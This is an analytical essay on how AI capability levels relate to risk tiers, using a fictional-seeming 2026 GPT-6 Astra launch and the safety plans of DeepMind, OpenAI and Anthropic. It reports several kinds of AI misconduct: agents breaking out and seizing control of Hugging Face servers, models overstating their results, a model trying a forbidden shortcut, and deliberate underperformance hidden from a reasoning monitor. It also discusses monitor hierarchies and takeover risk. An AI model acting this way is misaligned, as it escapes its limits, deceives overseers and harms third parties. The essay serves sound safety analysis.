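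Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview that The News International covered in November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown quickly in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for any help AI gives in building its successors. In that looser sense, AI could be important to the work without having raised the pace above its historical rate.

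### Can models invent as well as build?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested a more inventive part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results.

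The result is strong evidence that these two models could not have replaced a company's researchers. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a model can speed up research by writing software and running experiments while people supply the ideas. The result covers only one problem, and stronger models have come out since. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Those newer models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results show little about whether they could have invented it.

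### Pace in one company and breadth of ability

A company meets the acceleration route by improving faster than it used to, whereas a capability ladder ranks systems by what they can do now. In a hypothetical example, company A's best model scores 100 on a general index, and the company's yearly gain has doubled from 10 to 20 points. Company B's best model scores 130, and its yearly gain is a steady 15 points. Only company A has doubled its pace, but company B will have the stronger model for the next six years if both rates hold.

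The determination also applies only to Anthropic, and the pace of progress may differ elsewhere in the industry. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up, and METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Part of the gap could arise because the companies' internal indexes may weight skills differently.

A rise in the index may also be narrow. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's index probably leans toward coding and agentic tasks. Rapid gains on those tasks could double the measured pace while the model improved slowly at visual puzzles, teaching or remembering what it learned last week. The model might then stay at the same level as defined in *Levels of AGI*.

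The strongest reason to expect broader gains is that faster research could soon fix such weaknesses. Cotra argues that better models would help researchers build still better models even faster, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same account of research also gives a reason for caution, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace as good ideas become harder to find and experiments compete for computing power.

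## How the launch of GPT-6 Astra mixed the two scales

In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, and the company's president suggested that the model was AGI. The two statements came two days apart and relied on different evidence. But news reports often put them in the same headline or summary, which made it easy to mistake one for proof of the other.

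### The week of the launch

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the announcement as a story about hacking and access.

The podcast Sources had scheduled an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the same day, according to its *Trailer*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in the interview. But he suggested that AGI was "sort of" here.

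OpenAI released Astra on Thursday, September 3. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes that exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site.

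The Critical rating was a formal company decision with a written definition and consequences for the release, while Brockman's remark was a personal opinion about a term that Altman had just dismissed as marketing.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

The Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-defended systems without human guidance. The most relevant evidence therefore came from long tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

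OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, Astra had to break into a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and worked out within 12 hours how an ordinary user could take full control of it.

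Astra also did much better than OpenAI's previous leading model on tests with many separate tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same, with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploiting known flaws in many kinds of software (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
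| Attacks on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The perfect score is the least informative of these results. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. Its score fell from 100% to 39.0% on recent flaws, which suggests that memory had helped a good deal, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. Astra still scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent flaws.

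The security company Irregular's results from the FrontierCyber test fit less easily with the Critical rating. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical definition in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities matches this criterion, but the company described only two such successes in detail, so the evidence that Astra could beat a hardened target is stronger than the evidence that it could beat many. The rating was still reasonable, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on ability and an attacker could run the model for longer than the testers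 did.

### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick the models into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version can review and repair code but refuses to write a working attack, even to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

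OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. It encrypted stored copies of the model and required Astra to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. For outside customers, it added monitors that can pause a task. These sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

In one test, OpenAI recreated the situation that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a forbidden shortcut they could try. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut about half the time, while Astra never tried it.

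However, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to do badly on purpose and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that was secretly underperforming.

This weakness affects the ratings as well as the safeguards, because a model that hides its ability could be rated too low. But Astra was following instructions in that test, so the result shows an ability rather than a tendency.

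### The evidence for and against AGI

Brockman's main example of the AGI era was computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software much as a person does. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Brockman also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to learn unfamiliar games. The test's makers had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted the actions they needed. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning. This is good evidence that Astra can learn some new tasks efficiently, an ability that many definitions of AGI require.

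Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisation is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside a test. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model must decide for itself what to write down and remember. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should succeed in this set-up.

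The mathematics results are impressive but narrower. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240.

TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cited Astra's results on Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it trailed several Claude models, as signs that AGI might not have arrived. Trailing other models is weak evidence that Astra falls short of people, because hardly anyone could answer expert questions in so many subjects. If Astra's other abilities make it AGI, some of its rivals may be AGI too.

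OpenAI's charter sets a different test, which is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional tests in OpenAI's launch results, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. But OpenAI gave no score for people doing the same tasks, so the published results can't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition.

### Astra's other risk ratings

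Astra was not at the top of every risk scale:

| Category | Rating at launch | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | It broke into hardened software without expert guidance |
| Biological and chemical | High | It passed three of four warning lines for help to novices |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | It was still below the warning line on a test of fixing research bugs |

The High rating in biology was precautionary. OpenAI thought that two of the three tests Astra passed might be saturated, and one result depended on how the company counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions on that test correctly, which was below the warning line of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Astra stayed below the line on all four tests for Critical ability.

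To test for AI self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI considered a meaningful improvement but not enough for a High rating.

On the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI's formal judgement was that Astra had not reached High, the level of a mid-career research assistant. Both positions can be true, since the charter's definition of AGI requires only "most" valuable work. But Astra's lowest rating was in the category that reveals most about general progress.

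### How news reports joined the two claims

In its full headline, TechSpot welcomed the "AGI era" and called Astra OpenAI's "first Critical-rated cybersecurity model", but the article discussed the AGI evidence and the hacking evidence separately. Horne listed the Critical rating and Brockman's belief one after the other in a three-point summary. Fried led with AGI and mentioned the rating further down as background.

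Readers who saw only the headline or summary of these reports could have concluded that the Critical rating made Astra AGI, because both claims sounded like the top of some scale and neither was defined there. The reports themselves did not contain that argument.

Some reports also made the AGI claim sound more official than it was. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company itself considered Astra the likely start of AGI. By contrast, Constantin (2026) attributed the claim to Brockman in the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, and quoted the invitation to readers to "decide for themselves". Constantin also explained that the American government's review of Astra before release was voluntary and was not an approval.

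Similar test names caused a smaller mistake. Forlini reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's models were taking when they broke out in July. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

The day after the launch, The Next Web (2026) observed that the AGI claim had drawn most of the attention. Siegler had predicted this and found OpenAI's use of the term flippant. OpenAI had also placed a model in its top cybersecurity tier and restricted what people could do with it. This news had the practical consequences, but readers could easily have missed it.

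### What experts replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. He also objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and thought that no single test could cover all of it.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. Johnson told Information Age that without a stable definition, a high score on a test shows only that the model is good at that test.

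This objection is stronger than Walsh's. A system could fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy and still meet a definition of AGI that requires it to do only most tasks, but nobody can confirm or refute a claim of AGI without a definition of the term.

Another example came on September 6, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

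Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but also criticised Marcus. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 scheme with ten scored abilities, but then based his argument on ten requirements set out in a bet. Forrester thought several of these requirements described superintelligence. The criticism is fair because a capability ladder is useful only if its levels stay fixed. Scoring Astra on all ten abilities in the 2025 scheme would have given both sides a definite result to argue about.

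### Does a top risk rating mean AGI?

Because a risk tier can depend on one dangerous ability, Astra's Critical rating does not show that it is AGI.

A system could also be an AGI without reaching the Critical tier. If it matched the median professional in every occupation, it would be a Competent AGI in *Levels of AGI*, but it would probably not reach Critical in cybersecurity, because the median security professional can't break into a hardened browser alone.

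Still, some of what Astra did in the hacking tests is evidence of general ability. A model that works on a browser for 29 hours has to choose between approaches, notice when one has failed and keep track of what it has learned, and those skills are useful in many jobs.

### Is a model safe if it is not AGI?

Walsh and Johnson gave good reasons to doubt that Astra was AGI, but those reasons have no bearing on whether it can break into a browser. Someone who rejects Brockman's claim should still take the Critical rating seriously.

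The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that a model doesn't need to be AGI to pose this kind of danger. According to TechSpot, an internal model comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol led the attack, with help from Sol. The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, not Critical, and Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

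The public debate in 2025 had shown the same mismatch. In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Silicon Valley had cooled on the idea while worries about very powerful AI remained. Less talk of AGI did not reduce the risk from Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, for which Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted stronger biological safeguards that summer or shortly before it.

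A lack of general ability is still some reassurance about a permanent loss of control, which would require many skills at once.

### Do equal numbers mean equal progress?

Several AI scales have a level 3, but the number means something different on each:

| Scale | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks |
| OpenAI's five stages | Agents, which can take actions |
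| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | A standard of safeguards |
| RAND's security scale | A degree of protection against theft |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence together |

Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 protections, for example, didn't make it an Expert AGI, the third level in *Levels of AGI*.

Names can mislead in the same way as numbers. Critical may sound equivalent to the top of OpenAI's capability ladder because it is the higher of the company's two risk thresholds. The top stage of the ladder is an AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, which Astra's hacking tests did not measure.

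Even on a single ladder, people disagree about which level amounts to AGI. In January 2025, Altman said of OpenAI's five stages that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He hoped the stages would replace the yes-or-no question with a more specific account of progress, but the PYMNTS headline included the phrase "Passes AGI Threshold".

The mistake has some historical basis, since Anthropic's numbers originally also covered classes of model, and a higher number then suggested a more capable system. The order of the levels is still informative within one scale and one version of its rules.

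### Does a rise on one scale mean a rise on the other?

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol offer a direct test, since OpenAI rated both under the same framework within a few months:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | High | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry rating | High | High |
| AI self-improvement rating | Below High | Below High |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
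| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| SecureBio's test on human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |

The cybersecurity rating rose a full tier while the Intelligence Index rose by only 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, so the index had not reached its ceiling. Someone using the index to predict Astra's risk rating would have expected no change.

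Astra improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, but its biology rating stayed the same and its knowledge of human pathogens hardly changed. OpenAI's launch results may exaggerate the ARC-AGI-3 gain, because a footnote about a more favourable test set-up applies only to Astra's score. Even in the standard set-up, Astra scored eight times the figure OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ratings on the two kinds of scale often rise together, because developers improve many abilities in the same training run. Astra came from OpenAI's largest run so far and was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at mathematics, computer use and hacking, but only one of its three risk ratings rose.

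## Safety plans built around a named level of general capability

A level of general ability can also serve as a design target. Researchers choose a level that AI has not reached, work out what a system at that level could do, and develop safety methods that should still work on it. Such a target doesn't grade current models or require a company to have a safeguard ready by any particular time.

### Google DeepMind's plan for Exceptional AGI

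*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plan for preventing harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. The plan is written with Exceptional AGI in mind, the level in *Levels of AGI* at which a system matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shane Legg co-authored both papers.

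With most technologies, a developer can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear, but severe harms need to be prevented before they happen. However, if researchers design protections before they understand a danger, they have little evidence to guide them, and the protections may be useless or even counterproductive. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues propose preparing for abilities that they can foresee arising from current methods, and leaving more speculative dangers until there is more evidence.

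Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI to give a rough idea of how far ahead they are looking. Morris and colleagues had already associated many of the most severe risks with that level. But Shah and colleagues call the level illustrative, because different harms depend on different abilities and do not all appear at a single level.

They focus on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For misuse, they rely on the Frontier Safety Framework and its capability thresholds. For misalignment, they want to both train the model to pursue the intended goals and limit the damage if training fails. The company would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access, logging its activity and monitoring it constantly.

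The choice of level matters most for training. To train a model, people have to tell good outputs from bad ones, and they can't easily do this when the model knows more than they do. Shah and colleagues compare this problem to judging a move by AlphaGo. They propose amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. In one version, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it. Researchers planning only for chatbots weaker than their supervisors would need this method much less.

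### How the assumptions shape the plan

Shah and colleagues base the plan on five assumptions about AI progress:

| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's basic approach of learning and search with more computing power and data | Safety methods should fit into current ways of training models |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | People will need help from AI to supervise AI |
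| The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers should be able to introduce the protections quickly, so slower theoretical research is outside the plan |
| AI may speed up its own development | AI may have to do more of the safety work too |
| General ability will not leap ahead without a matching rise in computing power, data or research effort | Researchers can test methods on present models and leave much stronger systems for later |

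To examine whether AI research could run away with itself, they use a growth model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means that extra effort speeds up progress more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

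The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues put the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At that ratio, if λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. At a ratio of 1.2, each would take about 11% less time than the last. The median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but they were too uncertain to show whether the true ratios are. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway progress is plausible enough to prepare for. They acknowledge that their model ignores the computing power needed for experiments, which makes it overestimate growth, and assumes no new chips, which makes it underestimate growth.

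The assumption about leaps matters most, because it justifies leaving stronger systems for later. It allows for very fast progress in calendar time, as long as the inputs rise too. It also allows for some surprises, if they are rare, limited to a narrow skill and not so large that a model goes from hopeless to reliable in one step. In ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded six times. This jump roughly fits the description, because it concerned one area and the stronger model still often failed. But the two models came out only two months apart, which is little time to build a new protection.

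In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah expected to see problems coming because researchers can already work on challenges such as overseeing superhuman systems. Shah acknowledged some risk when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, since methods that had worked until then might fail. Wiblin pushed back on the case for optimism. Success with present models is indeed weakest as evidence at that point, because no earlier system will have had the same opportunity to take over.

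### What Google DeepMind left for later

Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence and AI that edits its own weights to future research. They expect AI to replace human researchers in AI development before superintelligence arrives, so each generation of aligned AI could help align the next. This depends on training having succeeded in aligning the AI. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't ensure that the model does its best work on alignment research, and people may struggle to spot sabotage in work that is new to them.

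They also defer goal drift, in which a model learns so much while working that its goals change after its developers have tested it. In April 2025 they thought AI was still far too weak at this kind of learning. They noted that the ARC-AGI benchmark was built to test the same skill, and urged researchers to keep watching it. Less than a year and a half later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, at least when the set-up preserved its earlier reasoning. Learning the rules of a game doesn't change a model's goals, but the result weakens one of the main reasons for deferring the problem.

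In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called the 2025 paper the best account of their team's overall vision, but the team's daily work had changed. The team used to favour conceptual methods that might work even on superintelligence, and it avoided the immediate problems of Google's Gemini models. It now works on aligning current Gemini models because they are probably similar to the systems that will substantially speed up AI research. In practice, the team's nearest target is now a model that can do a particular job, speeding up AI research, and such a model could arrive well before Exceptional AGI.

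### OpenAI's Superalignment project

OpenAI chose a more specific target two years before Google DeepMind's plan. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

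The project therefore involved two levels of ability. OpenAI chose to prepare for superintelligence, which it described as much more capable than AGI, because it didn't know how fast AI would develop and preferred to plan for the harder case. The human-level automated researcher was meant to help with that work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's leaders, added that this researcher would have to be trustworthy.

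Trust is the difficult part of such a plan. Anthropic warned in a 2025 post that if AI models are misaligned, developers either lose the use of their best research tools or trust them and let them sabotage the work unnoticed. It thought developers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they had succeeded. OpenAI's team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its tests caught them. That would show whether the tests worked on the kinds of misalignment the team had thought to create.

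Shah and colleagues contrast their plan with OpenAI's because they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because they also expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. But their plan includes oversight and security methods that people can use before an AI is good enough to trust with alignment research.

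The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said this change had begun "weeks ago".

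About six people told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received the promised computing power. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than 20%. One said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

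The team had less time and fewer resources than it expected, so its closure is poor evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher was a good target. It does show how easily a company can abandon a research plan. No release depended on the team's progress, so OpenAI could keep releasing models while the team lacked resources.

### An AI intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course to have an AI assistant as useful as a research intern by September 2026. He said a system that could do a researcher's whole job would follow by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

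On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal by its own measurements. The paper defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Fortune (2026) also reported that the judgement was based on the company's own metrics.

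A researcher still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

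OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition, since an intern works under direction and the definition sets no minimum success rate. The definition would also cover a much more reliable system, so the announcement gives little information about how much work OpenAI can safely delegate.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a rating below High for AI self-improvement. The two judgements are compatible because High requires the ability of a mid-career assistant rather than an intern. So the research goal and the risk tier measure nearly the same ability, but only the tier requires safeguards.

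OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Part of its reasoning, carried over from Superalignment, is that a system that can do AI research could also do alignment research. OpenAI gave Superalignment a deadline for solving a safety problem, but its new deadlines are for creating a capability. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. If safety work falls behind, meeting the 2028 goal could make the company less safe. OpenAI says it would slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable.

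### The Checklist

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) divides a developer's safety work into stages according to what its best models can do. Sam Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic but was giving a personal view. The dividing line is transformative AI, which could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research.

| Chapter | The best models | Expected AI Safety Level | Examples of tasks |
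|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Preparation | Not yet transformative | ASL-2, ASL-3 or early ASL-4 | Build monitoring, write tests for the next levels, protect weights from all but the most sophisticated state attacks |
| 2: Making the AI systems do our homework | Beginning to be transformative | ASL-4 | Find out how to align substantially superhuman AI, protect weights from the most advanced states, test models constantly |
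| 3: Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | ASL-5 | None |

Bowman deliberately left the last chapter empty. In his view, the company should have solved the main safety problems by then, because events would move too fast for it to recover from a major mistake. Institutions with democratic legitimacy should make any important decisions that remain.

Most of the work falls in Chapter 1, even when it serves a later chapter. For example, Bowman wanted strong tests for ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3, because a good test takes many attempts to develop. A company that waited until the tests no longer seemed premature would have to make decisions with serious consequences using tests it had barely tried out.

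The chapters form a capability ladder, with a risk tier for each level. Bowman acknowledged that this structure assumes "risk levels and capability levels track each other". He took the list of tasks more seriously than the chapters.

Bowman expected early transformative AI to need security against most state attacks, and only later models to need security against the best-resourced states. A commenter on the essay argued that the stronger protection should come a chapter earlier, because an AI able to speed up research more than fivefold would already be worth a top-priority attack by a state. The commenter also thought Bowman's aim of perfectly solving alignment in Chapter 2 needed concrete research proposals and a clearer account of what would happen afterwards.

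Anthropic's later policy supports the point about security by recommending that the industry protect models against leading states once the models reach the threshold for automated research, without waiting for broadly superhuman AI. In the chapters, Bowman expected AI to speed up research greatly once models began to be transformative, but Anthropic determined that it had met its acceleration threshold while its latest released model was still not close to replacing its research staff.

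Anthropic has also stopped using ASLs to plan for future models. This removes the link between Bowman's chapters and the company's risk tiers, but most of the tasks are still relevant.

### What a target level is good for

A target capability level gives researchers a way to reject safety methods that work only on current models. For example, having staff read everything an agent does may look excellent in a trial today, but it would fail with thousands of agents that work faster than people can read and know more than their reviewers. Researchers who test only on today's models might not discover this until they already depend on the method.

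It also gives them time. Suppose a new protection takes 18 months to develop, and forecasters expect the dangerous ability to appear in 12 to 36 months. If the company starts work only when a model has the ability, it must hold that model back or run it without the protection for 18 months. If it starts now, the longest possible gap is 6 months.

A general capability level is particularly useful in planning for loss of control, because researchers can't list every route to disaster in advance. They can still ask whether their methods would work on a system that is better than its supervisors at planning, persuasion and programming. For this reason, Shah and colleagues chose methods that should work across many abilities.

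The main weakness of these plans is that real systems are unlikely to gain these abilities evenly. A model could match the top 1% of programmers while doing worse than most people at managing a long project. It would not be an Exceptional AGI, but its programming would already be too good for most reviewers to check. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without being Exceptional at most tasks, so a company that saved its strongest protections for that level would have introduced them too late.

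People may also disagree about whether a level has been reached. After Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026, Legg rejected the claim. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story, said that Legg thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI and still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He also warned that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety measures. A rule that began with "once we have AGI" would already apply in Brockman's view but not in Legg's.

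This objection is weaker against Google DeepMind's plan than against such a rule, because Shah and colleagues want protections that a company can introduce at any time. The greater risk is that managers take false comfort from the plan, believing that misalignment becomes serious only near Exceptional AGI, and so may fund the research without requiring anyone to use the results. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework had thresholds for misalignment, but it called them exploratory and "for illustration only" and attached no explicit limits on acceptable risk to them. Five months after publishing a detailed research plan for misalignment, the company therefore still had no firm rule for when misalignment made a model too risky to use.

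### Using a level and a tier together: the case of monitoring

A company can avoid much of this trouble by using the target level to decide which safeguards researchers prepare, and a risk tier to decide when those safeguards must be working. Monitoring AI agents, which means checking what they do and stopping harmful actions, could work this way.

An Exceptional AGI would be too fast and too capable for people to monitor without help. Shah and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchy of monitors. An automated monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one, and the hardest cases get the most thorough review. In an invented example, agents take a million actions a day. The first monitor passes on 1% of them, or 10,000, and the stronger monitor passes on 1% of those, leaving 100 for people to examine.

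Suppose a weaker monitor flags 95% of harmful actions, a stronger monitor recognises 90% of those and passes them to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%, of harmful actions. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 86%, because they never see what the automated monitors miss. Planning for a very capable agent therefore directs research toward better automated monitors.

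Shah and Farquhar's team began prioritizing practical work on monitoring about two years before their July 2026 summary, when it seemed plausible that the company would soon need it. Much of that work concerns the reasoning that models write out before they act. The team argues that this text is most informative on difficult tasks, which a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. The team is also preparing for models whose reasoning people can't read, and has helped build monitors for agents that Google uses internally.

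The team credits the Frontier Safety Framework with prompting Google to develop protections well before it needed them. Engineers can use a risk tier's threshold to see what they will have to deliver, even if no model has reached it yet. This early notice is useful because complicated changes to a company's systems take a long time. Google DeepMind says that it also applies some protections before a model reaches the relevant threshold.

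OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows what happens when protections come late. It had to pause some training after its agents' break-in, and in August it restricted work on Astra as a precaution. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restrictions applied to the model that had caused concern, as a tier's restrictions should, and had little effect on the total amount of training. Any danger common to all of OpenAI's agents would require monitoring the other models too.

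According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind's framework states that the company does not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient if models become much better at reasoning about how to achieve their goals. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's new forum on AGI, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping AI reasoning readable. They found it worrying that Astra's reasoning had become less transparent, according to 凤凰网.

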